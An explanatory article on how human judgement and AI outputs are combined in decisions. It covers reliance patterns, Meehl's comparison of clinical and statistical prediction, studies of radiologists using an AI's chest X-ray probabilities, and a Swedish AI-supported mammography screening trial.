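# How human judgement and machine output are combined in decisions

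## How a person's judgement and a machine's output can be combined

In human–machine decision-making, a person and a machine make one decision together. A radiologist may read an X-ray alongside a program's estimate of disease, a judge may set bail with a statistical risk score on file, or a driver may take over from a car that has been steering itself. The machine can be anything that turns data into an output by a rule, from a points table worked by hand to a large language model. Psychologists, statisticians, engineers and computer scientists have studied such pairs, and the subject is older than the computer. In the 1920s, a sociologist in Illinois compared a points table for parole with the opinions of prison psychiatrists.

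People usually bring in a machine hoping that person and machine will catch each other's mistakes. Whether they do depends on how good each is, how much their mistakes overlap, and what the person does when the two disagree. It also depends on how they are combined, since in some arrangements the person never sees most of the cases.

### What passes between them, and who decides

| Form | What passes | Who decides |
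|---|---|---|
| Advice | The machine gives a label, a probability or a recommendation | The person, in every case |
| Deferral | A sorting rule sends each case to one side | Whichever side receives the case |
| Approval | The machine proposes an action and waits | The person, but only yes or no |
| Takeover | Control of a running task | The machine, until the person resumes control |
| Ratings for training | People's scores for a machine's outputs | The retrained machine, in later cases |

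Advice is by far the most popular of these arrangements in research, according to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The person sees the machine's output, weighs it and can override it (decide against it).

Deferral saves labour because the person handles only some of the cases. Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing obviously prohibited posts and sending ambiguous ones to a human moderator who knows the cultural context. Ideally, a case goes to the person when their chance of being right on similar cases is higher than the model's confidence in its own best answer. If the model is 70% confident that a post breaks the rules, and moderators get such posts right 80% of the time, a moderator should decide. If the model is 90% confident, it should decide alone. This rule works only if both numbers are calibrated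 (a calibrated 70% forecast comes true 70% of the time). The moderators' 80% is harder to estimate. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the sorting component must be calibrated finely enough to identify where the person is better and where the model is, and that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe.

Some systems use a formula to combine a person's answer with a machine's, so that neither answer alone determines the decision. Astronomers have identified supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's.

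Approval resembles advice, except that the machine's proposal goes ahead unchanged once the person says yes, and the person may never see the alternatives. With takeover, the difficulty is knowing when to step in. The machine keeps acting until the person does, so doing nothing is in effect a decision to let it continue. Ratings work in the opposite direction from the other methods. People score a machine's outputs, or pick the better of two, and training adjusts the machine towards their preferences. No single rater decides anything, but together the raters shape every later output. If those outputs then change how people judge, the result is a feedback loop.

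### Eight reliance patterns

Reliance is the degree to which the final decision follows the machine's output. To measure it properly, an experimenter has to know what the person would have said without the machine. So in many studies the person answers first, then sees the output, then gives a final answer. The first answer, the output and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) names all eight and counts them in several medical studies. The counts below come from one in which radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI.

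| Person at first | Machine | Final | What happened | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | Both agree and the answer stands | beneficial reliance | 947 |
| right | right | wrong | The person drops a right answer that the machine had confirmed | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| right | wrong | right | The person rightly overrides the machine | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
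| right | wrong | wrong | The person gives up a right answer for a wrong one | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| wrong | right | right | The machine's output corrects the person | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| wrong | right | wrong | The person holds on to a wrong answer | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | wrong | right | The person drops a wrong answer that the machine had confirmed | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
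| wrong | wrong | wrong | Both agree and the answer stands | detrimental reliance | 82 |

(The label "beneficial over-reliance" is awkward. Over-reliance ordinarily means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. A person who takes good advice has done neither.)

In terms of the table, augmentation means that the final answers are right more often than the person's first answers. Synergy, which many authors call complementarity, means that the final answers are also right more often than the machine's. The radiologists were right at first in 1,181 of 1,548 judgements, or 76%. The final answers were right in 77% and the machine's in 80%, so there was slight augmentation but no synergy.

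The table also shows why. When only the machine was right, the radiologists accepted its answer 46 times and rejected it 238 times. Overall, they kept their own view in 87% of disagreements, although the machine was right in 56% of them. Automation neglect means giving a machine's output too little weight relative to one's own information. In 21 cases, radiologists made the opposite error, automation bias, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

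Synergy is only a relative standard, and *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists its limitations. Two poor judges can achieve it by performing slightly less poorly together. Nobody can compute it until the truth about each case is known, so it doesn't help someone facing a new disagreement. A tiny gain also counts the same as a large one, however much time and attention it took.

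### A person at 80% and a machine at 85%

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a machine 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one is no more or less likely to err when the other does. Multiplying the rates gives the frequency of each of four kinds of case.

- Both are right in 68% of cases (0.80 × 0.85).
- Only the machine is right in 17% (0.20 × 0.85).
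- Only the person is right in 12% (0.80 × 0.15).
- Neither is right in 3% (0.20 × 0.15).

On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer, so the 3% looks just like agreement and nobody has a reason to look again. If the pair leaves agreements alone, everything depends on the 29% of cases in which they differ. Let q be the share of those disagreements that the pair settles correctly. Then

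accuracy = 0.68 + 0.29q.

Consider a person who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time, answering questions with two possible answers and making errors independently. Both are right in 68% of cases, and they disagree in 29%. If they settle a share q of their disagreements correctly, the pair's accuracy is 0.68 + 0.29q. The pair beats the person when q is above 0.41 and the machine when q is above 0.59. If they settle every disagreement correctly, the pair is right 97% of the time.

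The two thresholds are less arbitrary than they look. Someone who always sides with the machine settles 17 of every 29 disagreements correctly, which is 0.59, and ends up exactly at the machine's 85%. Someone who always sides with the person gets 12 in 29, or 0.41. A coin toss for each disagreement gives 82.5%. So the pair can beat the person without anyone having any insight into who is right, while beating the machine requires some real ability to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. (The radiologists above settled 49% of their disagreements correctly. Tossing a coin would have served them about as well.)

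All this changes when errors are correlated. Keep the same 80% and 85%, and let the share of cases that both get wrong vary:

| Both wrong | They disagree | q needed to beat the person | q needed to beat the machine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 100% |
| 3% (independent) | 29% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 97% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 90% |
| 15% | 5% | above 0 | impossible | 85% |

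As the mistakes overlap more, there are fewer disagreements, and the machine is right in a larger share of them. In the last row the person is never right when the machine is wrong, so no amount of skill in settling disagreements can produce synergy. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. An answer that both give is right 96% of the time (68 cases in 71) when their errors are independent, but only 88% of the time when both are wrong in 10% of cases. A person who still treats the second opinion as independent commits correlation neglect and becomes overconfident.

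Some overlap in errors is normal, since a blurred image is hard for everyone. In another of the studies that Campagner and colleagues tabulate, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. Doctor and machine were both wrong in 13% of judgements, when about 6% would be expected if their errors were independent. Overlap is also a problem for formulas that merge the two judgements. One well-known method multiplies the model's probabilities by the person's past error rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and that the merged probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated.

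### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

The oldest evidence on whether people can tell when a machine has gone wrong is discouraging. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared forecasts by clinicians with forecasts by formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if released. Meehl, a psychologist, concluded that the formula would never do worse than the clinician when both had the same information, there were few possible outcomes, and performance was averaged over many cases.

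The earliest study Meehl found was from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and predicted success on parole for anyone with at least ten. His method was right for 86% of the men it marked as safe and 51% of those it marked as risks. Two prison psychiatrists, who could also answer "uncertain", were right for 85% and 80% of the men they thought safe, and 30% and 51% of those they thought risky. Later, larger reviews also favoured formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites one from 2000 that covered 136 comparisons. Formulas were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of them and roughly level in 48%, while clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%.

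Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition. Suppose 70% of a group of prisoners with identical data will reoffend. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so lower is better. Saying 70% for everyone in the group scores 0.21, and no other single number does better. A clinician who says 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half, on hunches that carry no information, scores 0.25. The same reasoning applies to every group of people with identical data, so when forecasts are judged by their average score on fixed data, the best possible forecaster is a table of past rates.

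The argument holds only if past rates resemble future ones, the table was built competently, and the clinician knows nothing that the table leaves out. In practice, rates drift. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

Meehl's most famous example illustrates that last condition. A table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, and will be right to override the table. Broken-leg cases are the natural source of synergy because the person is right, the machine is wrong, and the person can see why.

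Meehl accepted that such cases exist, but people also see broken legs that are not there. He proposed recording how often clinicians are right when they declare a case to be different, and ignoring them if they are still less accurate than the table. In the 80/85 example, the person alone is right in 12 cases out of 100, and the machine alone is right in 17. If the person correctly overrides the machine in six of those 12 cases, the pair beats the machine only if the person wrongly overrides it in fewer than six of the 17. Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this condition.

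The number of broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the machine lacks, also depends on what the machine can read. In 1954 a formula could use only what somebody had coded as numbers. Language models can now process a patient's written records, so a fact that a nurse has noted in the file may no longer be available only to people.

### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, a person can go part of the way towards the machine. Psychologists measure the distance as the weight of advice:

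weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, hears that a program estimates 300, and settles on 240. They have moved 40 of a possible 100, so they gave the program's estimate a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it outright. If the person and the adviser are about equally good at estimating, it is generally best to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give human advisers' estimates a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35.

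In an experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice as a fraction of the distance, averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The paper calls this preference algorithm appreciation, and reports it again for forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment predicted the opposite.

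Many people read *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) as showing a general distrust of machines. In its first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Before the forecasts that counted, some practised with feedback on their own accuracy, some saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some did both and some did neither. They all then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate throughout, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale once people had seen its errors, while seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The pattern also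 held in a task where people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecast.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. The aversion came from watching the model make mistakes, whereas participants in the photograph experiment never learned how good the advice was. This difference cannot fully explain the papers' results, because in an older experiment on logic problems, people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err.

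A second difference is whose judgement the machine replaces. Logg and colleagues found that people relied less on an algorithm when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. In matters of taste, such as books, films and jokes, people have preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This fits the matchmaking experiment better than the photograph experiment, in which participants were guessing for their own chance of a prize.

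People seem more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. There may be no general preference for humans or algorithms, though. *In Praise of Computation* gave people in diverse settings a simple choice between the two, and they split about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, though many others did not move at all.

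People preferred the algorithm's advice to other people's, but this "appreciation" does not mean that they gave it enough weight. In the photograph experiment, the advice was 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 guesses and one pound from the truth. It therefore deserved far more than half the weight, but people gave it at most 0.45.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, distinguishes trust from reliance, so these results cannot all be described as findings about trust. Trust is a person's attitude, an expectation that the machine will do well when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, while reliance is behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An overworked clerk may follow a program they distrust because they have no time to check it, and someone who enjoys driving may switch off a cruise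 control they trust completely. Lee and See aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the machine can do, rather than simply more trust.

The admissions experiment shows the gap between trust and reliance. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts rated their confidence in the model and in themselves almost equally, at 2.63 and 2.66. Yet across the five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues report, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. If reliance simply followed trust, their choices would have split about evenly, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed this preference.

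## Radiologists shown an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays

The weight of advice measures how far people move towards a machine's answer. How far they should move depends on how much new information the answer gives them. A radiologist and an image model look at the same X-ray, so the model's output partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's probabilities when assessing chest X-rays. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the results below are from the August 2026 version. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average.

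### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists always saw the image. The experimenters independently varied whether the screen also showed the AI's probability for each finding and whether it showed the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For each patient, radiologists set a slider to the probability that a finding was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

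The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers published in 2019, seven years before the latest version of the paper. They trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and it uses only the image. The patient's history is therefore a possible source of broken-leg cases, in which the radiologist knows a decisive fact that the AI lacks.

Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so comparing a group that had the AI with one that didn't would have required a very large sample, which would have been expensive to hire. Instead, every radiologist worked both with and without the AI. There are several ways to arrange this, each with a drawback, and the experimenters used three.

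| Radiologists | What each one did | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions, and saw no patient twice | Cannot show how the AI changes one radiologist's view of one patient |
| 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look might help by itself |

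Memory doesn't seem to have affected the results much. In the four-session version, radiologists moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The average results were also similar across the three versions.

Scoring the answers was harder because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mainly order it for patients they already suspect of having the condition. So the experimenters asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' five probabilities averaged more than 50%, and "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal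 heart or central chest).

### No gain on average

To compare the AI with the radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's probability with the AI's scored 0.88, better than 86% of them, so there was something to gain from using both. (The AI's lead varied by finding. For a collapsed lung, it beat only 43% of radiologists.)

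The AI's output reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own by 18%, but it did not bring their probabilities closer to the panel's verdict. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from that verdict, coded as 1 or 0. The AI's output increased that distance by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

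The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding improved the radiologists' answers when that probability was very low, but made them worse when it was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who were unsure on their own benefited from the AI, while those who had confidently ruled a finding out did worse with it. Very few cases had an AI probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of high probabilities.

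Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same radiologists' answers, counting each as right or wrong. Across 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. This is still a small gain, given that the AI outperformed most of the radiologists on the main findings.

The losses are more surprising. Someone who uses information correctly cannot do worse on average by having more of it, because they can always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have made some mistake in using the AI's output.

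### Updating a belief in odds

The standard for using evidence correctly is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To take in a new piece of evidence, multiply the odds by a factor: how many times more likely that evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(radiologist's own odds) + log(factor for the AI's output).

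The factor has to allow for what the radiologist already knows, because an AI output that would be striking to someone who had never seen the X-ray may add very little to what the radiologist has learned from looking at it.

Real people may give either term too much or too little weight, so Agarwal and colleagues add two numbers:

log(new odds) = d × log(radiologist's own odds) + b × log(factor for the AI's output).

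An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses the right factor. A radiologist shows automation bias if b is larger than d, and automation neglect if b is smaller. Correlation neglect is the separate mistake of using the factor that would be right if the AI's output were independent of the radiologist's own evidence.

To estimate b and d, the experimenters needed the same radiologist to assess the same patient with and without the AI, which 68 of the radiologists did. They took each radiologist's own odds from the probabilities given without the AI. To estimate the factor, they trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict. They then compared two versions of the rule, one in which radiologists allow for shared evidence and one in which they don't.

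The version with correlation neglect fitted much better. The radiologists gave their own evidence close to full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that would have been correct if the two were independent (b = 0.26).

### One shadow counted twice

Suppose a disease has prior odds of 1 to 9, and the X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have the disease. The radiologist's odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then gives an output that, taken by itself, would also multiply the odds by 4. How much this output should change the radiologist's estimate depends on where that factor came from.

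| What the AI reacted to | Correct answer | Radiologist who treats it as separate evidence, at full weight | The same radiologist, at a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist had not noticed | 64% | 64% | 39% |
| The same shadow | 31% | 64% | 39% |

If the AI picked up something new, the odds should rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If it reacted to the same shadow as the radiologist, it has added nothing, and the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who multiplies the odds by 4 again in that case counts the shadow twice and wrongly arrives at 64%.

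The last column shows why under-weighting the AI's evidence is harmless on its own. (For simplicity, the radiologist's own odds keep their full weight, d = 1.) When the AI's evidence is new, the under-weighting radiologist goes from 31% to 39%, while an ideal reasoner would go to 64%. If the threshold for ordering a follow-up is 35%, both cross it, so the radiologist correctly changes the decision. If the threshold is 50%, the radiologist wrongly orders no follow-up, but would have made the same mistake without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any threshold, an under-weighter can miss some of the AI's benefit but is never worse off than without it, provided that d = 1 and the radiologist makes no other mistake.

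The guarantee no longer holds when the radiologist neglects correlation. In the second row, the correct answer is 31%, so any upward revision moves the radiologist further from it. With a threshold of 35%, the radiologist would order a follow-up that the evidence doesn't support. Under-weighting the AI limits the error, since 39% is closer to the correct answer than 64%. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more, without correcting the double counting, would make the error larger.

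Correlation neglect can even move people's estimates in the wrong direction. The panel found each of the two main conditions in about 15% of cases, so an AI probability of 30%, taken on its own, looks like evidence of disease. But if a radiologist has studied the same image and arrived at 60%, the AI's lower figure should probably reduce that estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence would instead raise the estimate to 65%, even at a weight of 0.26. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered theirs.

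Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by how the factor for independent evidence compares with the correct factor. Negative numbers mean that the AI's output brought the radiologists' answers closer to the panel's.

| Factor for independent evidence | Share of cases | Change for the radiologists | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct factor | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
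| Right direction, but too large | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists' three results, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, which explains why the average gain was so small. An ideal reasoner would have improved in every row.

### How secure is the model?

Automation neglect is the less certain of the two errors. The estimate of b = 0.26 depends on taking the radiologists' slider settings literally, but people use sliders differently, and someone who says 70% may be right only half the time. The experimenters also estimated the weights after converting each radiologist's probabilities into the frequencies with which the panel found the condition. This gave b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, which is hardly any neglect of the AI relative to the radiologist's own evidence. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best.

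The odds rule itself may be the wrong description. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its advice. Participants gave a probability before and after seeing an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants 61%.

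Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Under the odds rule, people who are nearly certain should barely move, and those near 50% should move most. A much cruder rule fitted the pooled answers better. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees with them and otherwise move it 56% of the way to 50%, so someone at 10% who hears "more likely over 21" would go to about 32%. The cruder rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42% for the odds rule, although the odds rule described roughly a third of individuals better.

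Those participants were not professionals, and they received a verdict instead of a probability. But when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data, they found signs of the same large movements away from confident beliefs. So b and d may summarise the radiologists' behaviour without describing how they think. The odds rule also underpredicts effects. In the top row of the last table, it implies an improvement of 0.018, but the radiologists improved by 0.095.

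### How much of the AI's information is new

The harm from double counting depends on how much evidence the person and the machine share. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove a general relationship that holds for squared error and several other common measures:

gain from seeing the AI's output = value of its added information − behavioural penalty.

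The value of the added information is how much an ideal reasoner who knows what the person knows would improve by also seeing the AI's output. The penalty is how far the person's actual answers are from the ideal reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than this value, the person does better without the AI.

To work out when that happens, Amin and colleagues consider a person whose only mistake is correlation neglect. They model the evidence as many small clues, some known to the person and some used by the AI. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A radiologist who notices everything in the image that the AI uses has an overlap of 1, however much else they know from the patient's history.

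The model measures information as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Call the precision of the background knowledge τ₀, that of the person's clues τ_H and that of the AI's clues τ_A, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with the AI: 1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T²

In the last line, 1 ÷ T is the error if no clues were shared, and the rest is the error added by overlap. Without overlap, correlation neglect adds no error, because the person's assumption of independence is true.

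Three patterns follow as the AI improves. The table shows one example of each. In all three examples, the background knowledge and the person's clues each have one unit of precision.

| Overlap | Person alone is best while the AI's precision is | Person with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | never | up to 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| Intermediate (67%) | below 0.67 | from 0.67 to 1.11 | above 1.11 |
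| High (85%) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When less than half of the AI's information is redundant, even a weak AI helps, and assistance remains the best arrangement until the AI is much better informed than the person. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm. At 67% overlap, an AI with a quarter of the person's precision raises the expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.510. The pair is then more accurate than either the person or the AI alone only within a fairly narrow range of AI precision. Above 75% overlap in this example, that range disappears, and the best choice is whichever of the two is better informed.

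Chest X-rays look like a case of high overlap, since the radiologist also sees the image, which is all the AI has. Nobody has measured the overlap, though, and a radiologist can miss things that a classifier detects. The model also suggests that if a newer AI extracts more from the same kind of image, its precision will rise but the overlap will stay roughly the same, which favours leaving cases to the AI alone. Giving the AI a new kind of input would change the overlap.

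All of this assumes that people never learn to account for shared evidence. If they reasoned ideally, using the AI alone would never be the best choice in this model, however good the AI became, because the person would always have something to add.

### Radiologist alone or AI alone

If radiologists combine their evidence with the AI's so poorly, it may be better to divide the cases between them. To work out how to do this for airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI at each level of the AI's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10 and tried a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis. They estimated from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm was typically half as costly as a miss.

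If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. As misses become more expensive, radiologists should take more cases, but never more than about 51%, and they should read most of those without seeing the AI's output. When the AI gives a finding a very low probability, its output helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better still. When the probability is intermediate, radiologists do better without the output. The most accurate division of cases also saves about $4.90 of reading time per patient.

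This is a form of deferral, simpler than the algorithms that learn which cases to pass on. A breast-screening trial has tested a related way of sorting cases on real patients. The experimenters calculated the result from the actual performance of the radiologists and the AI, so it does not depend on the odds rule or on the estimates of b and d.

It treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who has to open the image to look for a broken rib saves little time by leaving the lungs to the AI. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the AI had already handled the easy cases.

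### Could training correct the errors?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing cases between radiologists and the AI only if radiologists' mistakes can't be corrected. Correcting those mistakes would be worth a lot. If radiologists reasoned ideally, the main arrangement when misses are expensive would be a radiologist assisted by the AI. At $10,000 a miss, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases, because a human reading would not change the decision in them.

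Ordinary instruction does not seem to be enough for radiologists to use the AI's probabilities well. Before starting, the radiologists read how the AI had been developed and how accurate it was, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

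The experiment with photographs tested the effect of information about the AI more directly. Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how the AI had been trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each verdict for people over and under 21. These participants changed their beliefs in much the same way as the others. One reason may be that people already estimated the AI's accuracy about right on average. Another may be that accuracy is the wrong thing to teach, because people can know that an AI is right 76% of the time without knowing whether it goes wrong on the same faces as they do.

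Long experience with an AI might have a larger effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists in a large hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and a smaller share later. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have come to trust it too much, which is called automation bias. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which of the flagged clots were real.

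Martin found that, among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose confidence better matched their own accuracy gained more from it. Radiologists for whom this match was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more, a difference as large as the average gain from the AI. Training could therefore aim to help radiologists judge their own accuracy, but this is only a correlation, so such training might not produce the same gain.

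The objection may be right, but training would have to teach radiologists to judge how much the AI's output adds to what they have already seen. Feedback on individual cases might teach this better than a briefing. Changing the AI may also be easier than training radiologists. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's, leaving radiologists less to count twice.

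### A standard made of expert opinion

The results also depend on treating the average judgement of five specialists as the truth. Averaging removes some individual mistakes, but not the ones the specialists share. If all five misread a certain kind of shadow, an AI that reads it correctly is scored as less accurate. The specialists were also often unsure, and in more than a quarter of cases their average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

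Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions of the right answer. In the last two rows below, the standard for each radiologist is the average opinion of the other participants. Negative effects again mean closer agreement. The standard errors are all about 0.004.

| Standard | Radiologists the AI beats | Effect of the AI's output | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
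| Five experts, average above 50% | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Five experts, average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The AI's output does not help radiologists under any of these standards, but the benefit of the clinical history depends on which standard is used. It disappears when the standard comes from people who saw only the X-ray. The five experts had read the history themselves, so giving it to a radiologist would tend to bring the radiologist's answers closer to theirs, whether or not it brought them closer to the truth.

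The AI's superiority is the least stable result. Judged against the other participants' readings, it is an average reader or slightly worse. That comparison may be unfair to the AI, because radiologists recruited in the same way could share habits and mistakes, but the five experts could also share habits with the AI. This uncertainty matters most for the division of cases, which gives about half of them to the AI even when misses are very harmful. If the AI is only an average reader, it should handle fewer cases alone, and the experiment can't show how many without knowing what was wrong with the patients.

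## Breast screening where AI decides how many radiologists read each scan

A calculation suggested that the best way to use AI for chest X-rays was to divide the cases between the AI and the radiologists. A Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), has tried a more cautious division on real patients. An AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a woman's mammogram (breast X-ray).

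Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. More than 99% of the women screened have no cancer, and breast radiologists are in short supply, so the second reading is an obvious place to save time.

### How the trial worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half were assigned to AI-supported reading and half to ordinary double reading. Another 172 women declined to take part.

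In the AI arm, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score.

| Score | Radiologists | What they saw besides the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 or above on the finer scale (the top 1%) | Two | The same, with a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

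Radiologists could see the score from the start. They were instructed to turn on the marks, which were hidden by default, only at the end of the reading. They could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The same 16 radiologists read scans for both arms, and rolled a die before each session to choose the arm. The women did not know which arm they were in, but the radiologists did, so they may have read more or less carefully with the AI for reasons unrelated to its output.

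### More cancers from fewer readings

The AI arm needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control arm's 109,692. It still found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. The number of false alarms was almost the same (772 against 765), so a recalled woman was more likely to have cancer in the AI arm (30.5% against 25.5%).

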